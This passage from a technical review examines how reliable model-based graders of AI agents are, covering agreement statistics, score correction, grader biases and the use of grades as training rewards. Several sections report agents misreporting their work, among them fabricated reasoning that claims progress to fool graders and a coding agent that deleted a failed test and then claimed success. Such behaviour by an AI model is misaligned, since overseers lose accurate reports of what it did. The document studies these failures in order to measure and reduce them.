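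Five recent studies give very different impressions of how good these graders are. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 attempts at smartphone tasks, then tested 30 graders, each combining one of six grading methods with one of five models. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected labels for every step of 305 long desktop tasks. For *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office and technical work, human graders checked 941 verdicts on single rubric criteria.

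*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in correct customer-service runs to avoid needing human labels. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's automated grader with the professionals whose preferences it was built to predict.

| Study | Who set the correct verdict | What counts as one verdict | Agreement between people | Grader's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
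| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Two to four students per attempt, who discussed disagreements | A whole attempt | 88.4% | 76–91% correct |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | A trained annotator, with a reviewer | A step, a subgoal or a task | 95.4, 95.6 and 96.0 | 82.0, 94.1 and 93.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Human graders | One rubric criterion | – | 96% agreement, kappa 0.90–0.91 |
| Mohammadi | The program that planted the faults | A whole run | Not needed | Missed 14% of faults, flagged 0 of 100 correct runs |
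| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the occupation | A preference between two pieces of work | 70.8% | 65.7% |

Much of the spread comes from how clear the correct verdict was to the people who set it. In GDPval, graders pick the better of two legal briefs or slide decks, and experienced professionals often disagree on the choice. *MKA* (2026), a newer benchmark of professional tasks, applies GDPval's agreement measure to specific pass-or-fail criteria. People agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and with the model-based grader 96.2% of the time. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks used different model-based graders, but agreement between people was 29 points higher than in GDPval.

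In GDPval's measure of agreement, a score of 1 means that the grader or expert prefers the agent's work, 0 means the human's and 0.5 means a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two scores, averaged over the comparisons, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%. The professionals' agreement with each other is 20.8 points above 50%, and the grader's agreement with them is 15.7 points above, about three-quarters as much. OpenAI's summary, that the grader is within five points of the experts, is correct but makes the gap look small. The figures also leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably, for instance because it had no internet access.

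A grader can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, even though agreement between people is often called a ceiling for the grader. In *ProMemAgent*, GPT-5-mini agreed with the two annotators 95.3% of the time on average, while they agreed with each other 93.9% of the time. Two people who each make occasional mistakes will disagree whenever either of them makes one, so a grader that makes fewer mistakes may agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other.

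The smartphone study's figures need a similar adjustment before its grader can be compared with people. Two individual annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time, while the best grader agreed 90.9% of the time with the label they settled on after discussion. If annotators make independent mistakes, 88.4% agreement means each is right about 94% of the time, so the best grader was probably a little worse than a single annotator. A weak standard can also make a grader look worse than it is. In several of RAND's comparisons, a GPT-4.1 grader matched the experts at least as well as a small group of non-experts did, so the non-experts would have been a poor standard for measuring that grader's errors.

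When faults are planted in correct runs, the correct verdict is known. Mohammadi's program took runs that followed a refund procedure correctly and changed one step in each, so that, for example, the agent issued the refund without checking eligibility. A 14-billion-parameter model that checked every step caught 257 of the 300 faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. Nearly all the faults it missed were promises to the customer that the program had added to the final reply.

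The same model did much worse when it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. In four categories of fault, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the model flagged faulty and correct runs equally often, at rates between 34% and 76%. An 8-billion-parameter model caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every correct run. Its verdicts were right for 74% of the runs, yet its kappa was slightly below zero. Comparing each faulty run with its correct original shows when a grader catches faults without being able to tell faulty runs from correct ones. The method is limited because the researcher chooses the mix of faults, which may differ greatly from the mistakes that agents make on their own.

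### Steps, criteria and whole tasks

A grader's score can depend on whether researchers count steps, criteria or tasks. For *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each attempt and marked which subgoal each step addressed, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. It scored 82.0 for steps, 94.1 for subgoals and 93.0 for whole tasks.

Part of the improvement comes from the way the measures work. The step score averages performance on all four questions, and the model did poorly on two of them, scoring 61.9 on feasibility (people scored 91.6) and 74.7 on progress (people scored 94.1). The subgoal score depends only on completion. A subgoal counts as complete if the grader marks it complete at any step, so naming the wrong step doesn't lower the score. The task score compares the percentage of subgoals completed, so wrongly crediting one subgoal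 can cancel out missing another. The step score is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know where an agent went wrong, while the task score is enough for one who only needs a progress figure.

Small error rates on single criteria can add up over a whole task, as they did in *OpenComputer*. Li and colleagues found a 3.6% rate of disagreement between the grader and a person. If errors were independent, the two would disagree on at least one criterion in about a quarter of tasks with eight criteria. The effect on the score was small in Li and colleagues' sample, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. With strict scoring, two runs of the grader gave Claude Opus 4.8 scores of 52% and 56%, and the human graders gave it 54%.

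In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of personalised phone tasks, agreement was higher for whole tasks (97.0%) than for individual criteria (95.7%). This is probably because many attempts failed, and once an attempt has clearly missed one criterion, a mistake in grading another cannot change the verdict. Agreement on whole tasks is therefore not a reliable measure of agreement on criteria, or vice versa.

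The 96% agreement on *SkillForgeBench* comes from 50 tasks, one agent and one grading model, GPT-5.5. When Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the same attempts by Opus 4.8, the strict score was 30%, compared with 52% from GPT-5.5 and 54% from human graders. The two models ranked the three agents they both graded in the same order. The 96% agreement supports using GPT-5.5 as a grader for this benchmark, but it is weak evidence of how well another model would apply the same rubric.

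### Long records and opposite errors

Graders do best on questions they can answer from one place in the record. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares three models' verdicts with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 attempts by coding agents. The models agreed well with the annotators on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read certain files. They had difficulty judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined effect.

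On smartphone tasks, graders built on GPT-5-mini sometimes relied too much on the last screenshot and missed a success that was visible earlier. When Wang, Gu and colleagues gave a simple grader 48 screenshots from across the attempt instead of only the last one, its accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

Two graders can have the same overall accuracy but make different kinds of errors. On one group of smartphone tasks, graders built on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both right 88.8% of the time. The GPT-5.2 grader rejected 24% of the successful attempts, while the Qwen grader rejected only 6%. Their other published figures imply that the GPT-5.2 grader passed about 3% of the failed attempts and the Qwen grader about 14%. The two graders would therefore give the same agent quite different scores.

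### How errors change a score

Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, *t* the share of successful attempts that the grader passes, and *f* the false-pass rate. The grader passes a share *t* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures, so the observed success rate is

*o* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose a grader passes 95% of successful attempts (*t* = 0.95) and 15% of failed ones (*f* = 0.15). If the agent truly succeeds 20% of the time, the observed pass rate is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.31. More than a third of those passes are false, even though the grader judges 87% of the attempts correctly. An agent that never succeeded would still have an observed pass rate of 15%.

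Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an agent's score is too high when its true rate *p* is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *t*) and too low when *p* is above it. With these rates, the threshold is 75%, and an agent with a true rate of 90% would score 87%. The gap between any two agents' scores is a fifth smaller than the gap between their true rates.

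To correct the score, first rearrange the equation as *o* = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*. Subtracting *f* and dividing by *t* − *f* gives

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.31 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15) = 0.20. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires *t* to be larger than *f*. If the two are equal, the grader passes successful and failed attempts equally often, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart. This is true of the grader that fails everything, since both its rates are zero.

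The difference *t* − *f*, known as Youden's *J*, is a useful measure of a grader's quality. It increases with the average of the grader's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Among the 30 smartphone graders, that average was the best predictor of how closely success rates based on a grader's verdicts matched those based on human verdicts. The share of pass verdicts that were correct, which developers often quote, had no relation to whether a grader ranked agents in the right order.

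The worked example in the section on auditing automated checks made a similar correction by subtracting the wrong passes and adding back the wrong fails. That method uses the share of pass verdicts that are wrong and the share of fail verdicts that are wrong. Those shares change with the agent's success rate, so they apply only to the set of attempts the reviewers sampled from. The rates *t* and *f* can be used for a stronger or weaker agent, but only if the grader is as accurate on the new agent's successes, and on its failures, as it was on the old agent's.

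### How the wrong agent can come out ahead

If *t* and *f* are the same for two agents, grading errors shrink the gap between their scores but don't change their order, apart from random variation. The order can change if the grader is more lenient with one agent, perhaps because that agent's final messages are more persuasive.

Suppose agent A succeeds 30% of the time and agent B 25%. The grader passes 95% of successes by either agent, but it passes 5% of A's failures and 20% of B's. Their observed rates are

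A: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 32.0%

B: 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 38.8%.

B now leads by almost seven points, although A is the better agent. Correcting both scores with an average false-pass rate of 12.5% widens B's lead to about eight points, with estimates of 23.6% for A and 31.8% for B. Only correcting each score with that agent's own false-pass rate restores the true order.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He compared two models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with an answer key that gave the correct verdicts. On the biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when grading one model's answers and only 0.09 when grading the other's. The correction divides by *J*, so a value of 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the error rates by about 11. Correcting both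 models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. These were single answers rather than long attempts by agents, but the mathematics does not depend on the length of the work.

The remedy is to label some attempts by every agent in the comparison. This also allows a different correction, called PPI++, that does not divide by *J*. It starts from the experts' success rate on the labelled attempts and adjusts it if the grader's pass rate on those attempts differs from its pass rate on the others. For example, experts might pass 18% of the labelled attempts, while the grader passes 28% of them and 31% of the rest. The labelled attempts were then probably slightly harder than average, so the estimate rises from 18% toward 21%. How far it rises depends on a weight set to reduce random error. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable when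 the grader treated the agents differently, whereas the shared correction eventually did worse than no correction.

### Counting several tries

False passes do the most damage when a developer counts a task as solved after a single pass. If an agent passes *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimated chance of at least one pass in *k* tries is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen attempts are failures. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at a task it cannot do, and the grader wrongly passes one. Then pass@10 is 50% and pass@20 is 100%. The stricter pass^*k*, which requires every try to pass, is zero for any *k* above 1.

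Pass^*k* is vulnerable to false fails instead. The table assumes that the grader's errors are independent and that its false-pass and false-fail rates are both 5%.

| Tries | An agent that never succeeds passes at least once | An agent that always succeeds passes every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |

The 64% comes from 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, which assumes that the grader's errors are independent across attempts. This is close to a worst case, because errors are often tied to the task. If the grader misreads one task's rubric, it may pass every failed attempt at that task and none at the others. If this happened on 5% of the unsolved tasks, pass@20 across all the unsolved tasks would be too high by five points instead of 64. Real graders probably fall somewhere between these two cases. It takes little effort to have a person read the passing attempts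 on any task that an agent passed only once or twice in many tries, and those passes are the most likely to be false.

Even a single attempt can be misleading on very hard tasks. If an agent truly succeeds on 1% of attempts and the grader has these error rates, about 84% of the grader's passes will be false.

### The uncertainty from a small labelled sample

The corrected score is only as good as the estimates of *t* and *f*, which usually come from a few dozen or a few hundred labels. Suppose the grader has judged *n* attempts, and experts have separately labelled *m*<sub>*S*</sub> successes and *m*<sub>*F*</sub> failures. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate standard error for the corrected score:

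SE = √[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>*F*</sub> + *p*<sup>2</sup>*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*<sub>*S*</sub> ] / (*t* − *f*).

The first term under the root is the uncertainty from running a limited number of attempts. The second comes from estimating the false-pass rate, and the third from estimating *t*. Dividing by *t* − *f* increases all three, especially for a poor grader.

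In the earlier example, the observed rate was 31% and the corrected rate 20%. With 1,000 graded attempts, and 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the 95% range for the corrected rate is about 12% to 28%. If the developer treated *t* and *f* as exactly known, the range would appear to be 16% to 24%, which is much too narrow. With only 25 labels of each kind, the 12% to 28% range would widen to between 5% and 35%. Running more attempts would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels.

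When an agent usually fails, it helps to label more of the failed attempts, because the false-pass rate matters most. If the same 200 labels are divided into 160 failures and 40 successes, the range narrows to about 13% to 27%. The developer does not know in advance which attempts are failures, so Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with perhaps ten labels of each kind, before deciding how to divide the rest. They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a range less than ten points wide, but the corrected score there is zero and the part of the range below zero is cut off, so most developers should expect to need more.

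A perfect result on a small sample is also uncertain. Mohammadi's step-checking grader flagged none of 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half of the grader's warnings would be false if 5% of a company's real cases contained a fault.

These calculations assume that the labelled attempts are independent. The grader may misgrade ten attempts at one task for the same reason, so they provide less information than ten attempts at different tasks. Li and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly drawing new samples of whole tasks from their 50 and recalculating the result. Their grader disagreed with people on 3.6% of the 941 decisions, and this method gives a range of 2.2% to 5.4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same method to a corrected score. A model compared 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews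 of scientific papers, and its error rates were estimated from 164 labelled pairs. Each recalculation drew a new sample of papers and also varied the two error rates, so the published ranges include both sources of uncertainty.

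## Finding and reducing a model-based grader's biases

Some of a grader's errors are random, such as misreading a transcript that it would read correctly on another run. Bias is error that consistently favours one kind of agent or behaviour, such as confident writing or agents built on the same model as the grader. Running the grader twice on the same transcripts reveals only the random errors. A grader that accepts agents' claims without checking them will tend to give the same wrong verdicts both times, so it will look reliable.

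To find a bias, a developer can take a transcript, change one feature that should not affect the verdict, and grade both versions. Suppose the developer rewrites 100 failed attempts in a more confident tone. If ten verdicts change from fail to pass and ten from pass to fail, the grader is inconsistent but not biased. If nearly all the changes are from fail to pass, it is biased toward confident writing. The set should also include successful attempts, because a fix that makes the grader stricter may also make it reject good work.

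### Trust in the agent's own account

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applied this test to the reasoning that agents write between actions. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the reasoning in 800 transcripts of agents using websites, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. Nine models then graded the attempts.

In one task, the agent had to find a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, for 30 March to 2 April 2025, but it clicked on 31 March as the check-in date. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the mistake and graded the attempt as a failure. In the rewritten version, the agent's reasoning included claims that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date. The click was still on 31 March, but Gemini graded the attempt as a success.

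Invented progress of this kind raised false-pass rates the most. GPT-4o's rate rose from about 29% to 56%, which is 27 percentage points, or 94% in relative terms. The rise of "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract is also a relative figure. Relative figures can make a small rise look large when the starting rate is low. For example, o4-mini's false-pass rate rose by 117% in relative terms but by only 7.5 points, from a starting rate of 6.4%. Rewrites that made the tone more confident without adding any claims typically raised false-pass rates by 5 to 10 points.

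The published figures imply that, for every 100 failed attempts, about 30 verdicts changed from fail to pass and only about two the other way, so random inconsistency cannot explain GPT-4o's result. Weak image reading explains only part of the shift toward passing, since false passes still rose by 17.5 points when text descriptions replaced the screenshots.

Rewriting transcripts afterwards is somewhat artificial, so the study also ran two live agents on 50 tasks. Both used GPT-5 mini, but one had instructions to write confidently and play down problems. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o overstated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and another grader, GLM-4.1V, by 19.6. Training against such a grader could teach an agent to write this way even without instructions to do so.

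Two remedies helped somewhat. The first warned the grader to rely on actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. With this warning, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false passes by 18 points instead of 27. The increase shrank from 7.5 points to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for the smaller Pixtral-12B. The second remedy, which had the grader list the task's key requirements and check each one, had less consistent effects. With either remedy, false passes still rose by more than ten points for several graders.

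The graders in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 supplied the verdicts treated as correct for 500 of the 800 transcripts, and one person checked its accuracy on only 50 tasks.

Advani tested how well five graders from the same period could tell false claims from real successes in customer-service transcripts, where an agent's closing message often claims an action that never happened. Each grader's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 50%. No combination of grader and prompt scored above 65%, even when the prompt included the full specification of the task.

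The graders did even worse when both attempts had failed but only one agent had admitted it. In all 25 combinations of grader and prompt in this comparison, the grader was usually more suspicious of the honest agent. It picked the attempt with the false claim of success as more likely to have failed only 18% to 30% of the time. A developer who used such a grader to select agents would penalise them for admitting failure.

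*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used more recent graders, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on about 3,700 customer-service transcripts and compared two grading prompts. With one, the grader saw the customer's goal and every tool call and judged whether the agent had resolved the request within policy. With the other, it saw only the conversation and rated how satisfied the customer would feel.

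Overall, 40.2% of the attempts had failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among attempts that the better-informed grader accepted and 32.7% among those that the other grader rated as satisfying. People who read only for satisfaction did no better. Of the 40 conversations that a panel of three rated as satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed, nearly the same as the failure rate in the panel's whole sample (57.3%). Access to the tool calls clearly helped. But nobody rewrote the agents' claims in this study, so we can't tell from it whether the fabricated reasoning in *Gaming the Judge* would mislead newer graders.

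Agents also give misleading accounts in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 real coding sessions for severe overselling, meaning false or misleading claims of success that were blatant or had serious consequences. In one example of overselling, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

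Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff and systems. The combined rate is about 1%, and the rate of around 2% in Transluce's summary applies only to SWE-chat. A language model made these judgements too, using a rubric that the team refined to avoid false accusations, so it may have missed some cases. The rate is much lower than the one attempt in ten that Advani found on airline tasks, partly because Transluce counted only severe cases.

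### Self-preference

A grader may also be too lenient with work by its own model or by related models from the same developer. Higher scores for that work than for other models' work are weak evidence of this bias, because the work may be better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how graders from four families of open-weight models judged the same pairs of text answers, written by those families. The Yi grader preferred Yi's answers 49.7% of the time (counting ties as half), while graders from the other three families preferred them 42.1% of the time, so the Yi grader gave them an advantage of 7.6 points. Without this comparison, the Yi grader's 49.7% would look fair. Measured the same way, graders from all four families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A simpler measure, which compares a grader's support for its own family with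 its support for the others, mostly reflected which family wrote the best answers.

Another approach is to use work with known faults. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade one another's answers against criteria that code could verify. They measured self-preference as a ratio,

*R* = *f*<sub>own</sub> / *f*<sub>unrelated</sub>.

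Here *f*<sub>own</sub> is the false-pass rate on the grader's own work, the share of unmet criteria that it wrongly marks as met, and *f*<sub>unrelated</sub> is the average of the same rate across models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code should pass. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, yet its ratio was 20.15. This can happen if false passes are rare overall but concentrated in GPT-5's own attempts. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

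| Work being graded | Criteria checked | Criteria not met | Wrongly marked as met | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's own | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Ten unrelated models | 10,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 10/0.5, or 20. If the grader also wrongly rejected 300 criteria, it would have made 330 errors in 11,000 verdicts but would still be 97% accurate.

A much worse grader can also have a low ratio. One that wrongly passed 60% of its own unmet criteria and 40% of other models' would have a ratio of only 1.5. On LiveCodeBench, the small model Gemma-4B had a ratio of 1.54 and was right just 46% of the time. A developer should therefore publish both false-pass rates alongside the ratio. The difference between the rates, 9.5 percentage points in the table and 20 in the 60% and 40% example, measures how much more often the grader passes its own failures than other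 models' failures.

GPT-5's mistakes may also be subtler than other models' and so harder for any grader to catch. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately the 12 graders had judged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the original figure. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an uncertainty range of 0.48 to 2.53. That range includes 1, which would mean no self-preference.

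Self-preference can change a final score substantially when criteria are subjective. HealthBench grades medical chat answers on matters such as tone as well as accuracy. Code can't determine the correct verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models. They adjusted for each grader's general leniency and found that, relative to that vote, Gemma-4B raised its own score by almost 11 points out of 100 and GPT-5 raised its own by between 4 and 5. The GPT-5 result is more relevant because few developers would choose a model as small as Gemma-4B as a grader, and a difference of 4 to 5 points is still enough to reorder leading models. The two Llama models showed no self-preference on HealthBench, so developers need to test each grader separately.

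Models may also favour their own family when they grade agent transcripts. Bodhwani and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score agents on a seven-point scale. Opus gave higher scores, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. They attribute the larger gap to self-preference by Opus, but it could also arise if GPT-5.5 were too harsh on Claude agents. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models graded agents that handled customer complaints. Each favoured its own family most, though GPT-5's preference was the weakest.

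The bias barely affected the ranking of the 25 agent configurations in GAUGE, because most of them differed greatly in ability. Opus's ranking of them correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from the benchmark's own success checks. The bias matters more with a fixed pass mark, because an extra 0.75 points could lift a Claude agent over it.

### Order, length and language

When a grader compares two pieces of work, the order in which it sees them can decide the winner. Swapping them and asking again shows whether it does. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the share of verdicts that reversed after the swap ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's verdicts reversed on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset of long texts. A grader that chose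 at random would reverse its verdict on half the pairs, so a rate clearly above 50% means that the grader is choosing based on position.

The usual remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls and discards real differences in quality along with the bias. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, it would have turned 55.4% of the pairs into ties. These figures come from texts, not agent transcripts. Grading one attempt at a time avoids the problem.

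Length can matter for a single attempt too. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested this by padding good answers with repeated sentences. A small Qwen model preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. KC also designed nine similar tests for agent transcripts, such as repeating steps that add nothing, inserting a call to a nonexistent tool, or changing a value that the agent passed to a tool, but reports results only for text.

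Advani's experiments on AppWorld provide some evidence from agents. Advani gave the graders only the list of calls each agent had made to its apps, and they treated longer lists as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data. Advani then told them that reading alone cannot complete a task that requires a change. With this advice, GPT-4o's score for distinguishing false claims of success from admitted failures rose from 39% to only 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score dropped from 37% to 27%.

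To test for language bias, KC applied the same kinds of damage to answers in English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The Qwen model picked the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. When the order of the answers changed, its verdict stayed the same 63% of the time in English but only 48% in Swahili. KC used just ten original answers per language, so these gaps are a reason to test a grader for language bias, but their sizes aren't reliable. To test a grader of agents, a developer could translate the conversation, leave the tool calls and outcome unchanged, and compare the verdicts.

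### Reducing bias and what it costs

Hiding authorship from the grader is easy and removes at least one cause of self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated sets of story ideas. All the sets came from the same list of prewritten sentences, so none had a recognisable writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the sets' quality and excluded two graders whose ratings fell on two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. But sets labelled as the grader's own selection scored about 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.5 for sets labelled as another model's. It made no difference whether the label was true.

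Real transcripts have a recognisable style, which removing names will not hide. Pombal and colleagues asked the open-weight graders to guess which LiveCodeBench answers were their own. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers the graders recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't.

Using a grader from another model family avoids direct self-preference, but that grader will make its own errors. GPT-5.5 scored the GAUGE transcripts about 0.8 points lower than Opus, so a developer who switched to it and kept the old pass mark would probably reject more correct attempts. GPT-5.5 was also somewhat worse at ranking agents of similar ability. When two agents' true success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it ranked the weaker one higher 39% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus.

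A panel of models from different families can reduce self-preference, but it requires several calls per verdict. A majority vote among five models cut the ratio for GPT-5's LiveCodeBench answers from 20.15 to 4.18. On IFEval, the panel made no clear difference for any of its members. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of members also matters, changing 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel with equal numbers from each family.

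Using a panel of graders does little to correct errors that the graders share. When Bodhwani and colleagues averaged four graders' scores, the average favoured the weaker agent in 27 of 87 close pairs (31%), the same as the best single grader. Leaving pairs undecided when their scores were too close to call reduced the error rate to 14.8%. Repeated votes by one model are even less useful against bias. In Mohammadi's tests with planted faults, taking three votes instead of one tripled the number of model calls, caught slightly fewer faults (84.3% against 85.7%) and wrongly flagged one of the 100 correct runs.

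Removing the agent's reasoning also makes it harder for the grader to follow what the agent did. In *Gaming the Judge*, o4-mini recognised 80% of successful attempts with the reasoning and about 13 points fewer without it. That drop was larger than the one invented progress had caused in its accuracy on failed attempts. In Advani's results, removing only the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for spotting false claims from 58% to 64% but slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's.

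Strong warnings have a similar drawback. *Gaming the Judge* found that warning graders or removing reasoning lowered the share of real successes they recognized by 10 to 20 percentage points. Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how often agents succeed. Suppose it prevents nine false passes per 100 failed attempts and causes ten false fails per 100 successful ones. Over 1,000 attempts, it prevents 72 errors and adds 20 if the success rate is 20%, but prevents 18 and adds 80 if the rate is 80%.

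A more targeted method is to require the grader to quote, for each criterion, an action or tool result that supports its verdict. Ordinary code can then confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript. In the Beppu task, a quotation of the agent's click would have shown the wrong date. This requirement could cause false fails when an agent met a criterion but the transcript contains no proof, so the grader still needs the option to answer "Unknown".

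The closest measured equivalent is Mohammadi's instruction to check each step. It was tested on faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A grader that saw the complete transcript but had to judge only the reply flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than the correct runs they came from. With the instruction to check every step, the difference was 100 points. The procedure had only six steps, so this result is probably close to the best case.

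Developers can also use known outcomes to improve the rubric. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly revise a rubric to match the true results of τ-bench attempts. On new tasks, the revised rubric had a false-pass rate of 11.5%, compared with 17.3% for a generic rubric, and it accepted every correct attempt that the generic one did. This is a one-third reduction in false passes, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as a reduction of roughly half. The difference is only three transcripts, and a small model did all the grading, so a developer would need a much larger test before relying on the method.

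## Using grades as the reward in training

Using grades as the reward changes the model, so the grader's errors can teach it faulty behavior that persists after training. This makes the errors harder to fix than in a benchmark, where a developer can correct a biased score by relabeling a sample of attempts.

### One false pass among eight failures

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. Like the simple algorithm in the first section, GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, write the "advantage" of attempt *i* as

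*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean(*r*)) / (std(*r*) + ε),

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the attempt's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but the grader wrongly passes one. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The wrongly passed attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. With correct grades, all eight advantages would have been zero, so the update comes entirely from the grader's mistake. The update pushes the model toward whatever that attempt did and away from the other seven, which were no worse.

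A false fail does similar damage on easy tasks. If all eight attempts succeed and the grader rejects one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. But if the grader rejects the only success in a group, every reward is zero, and the model only loses the chance to learn from that success.

Training tasks are often hard, so it is not rare for the only pass in a group of attempts to be a false one. If the model always fails a task and the grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one false pass (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup> = 34%).

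### Errors unrelated to behaviour

These mistakes don't necessarily ruin the training. If false passes fall at random, each one pushes the model toward what a different failed attempt did. Over thousands of groups these pushes largely cancel out, leaving the average difference between successes and failures.

As before, let *t* be the share of successful attempts that the grader passes and *f* the share of failed ones. The average reward is *t* for a successful attempt and *f* for a failed one. After subtracting the group's average, the gap between them is *t* − *f*, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. With *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.15, the model gets 80% of the signal a perfect grader would give, and the reward still favors successful attempts on average.

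That figure applies before dividing by the standard deviation. In a large group where 20% of attempts succeed, this grader passes 31%, so its scores vary more than a perfect grader's would. Dividing by the larger standard deviation reduces the signal to about 69% of the perfect grader's.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that training improves the model if *t* − *f* is above zero, stalls if it is zero and can make the model worse if it is below zero. More computing power does not fix the problem when *t* − *f* is zero or below. The kind of error also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that on the paper's coding tasks, with *t* − *f* held at 0.3, the model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes. With correct grades, the score was 20.8.

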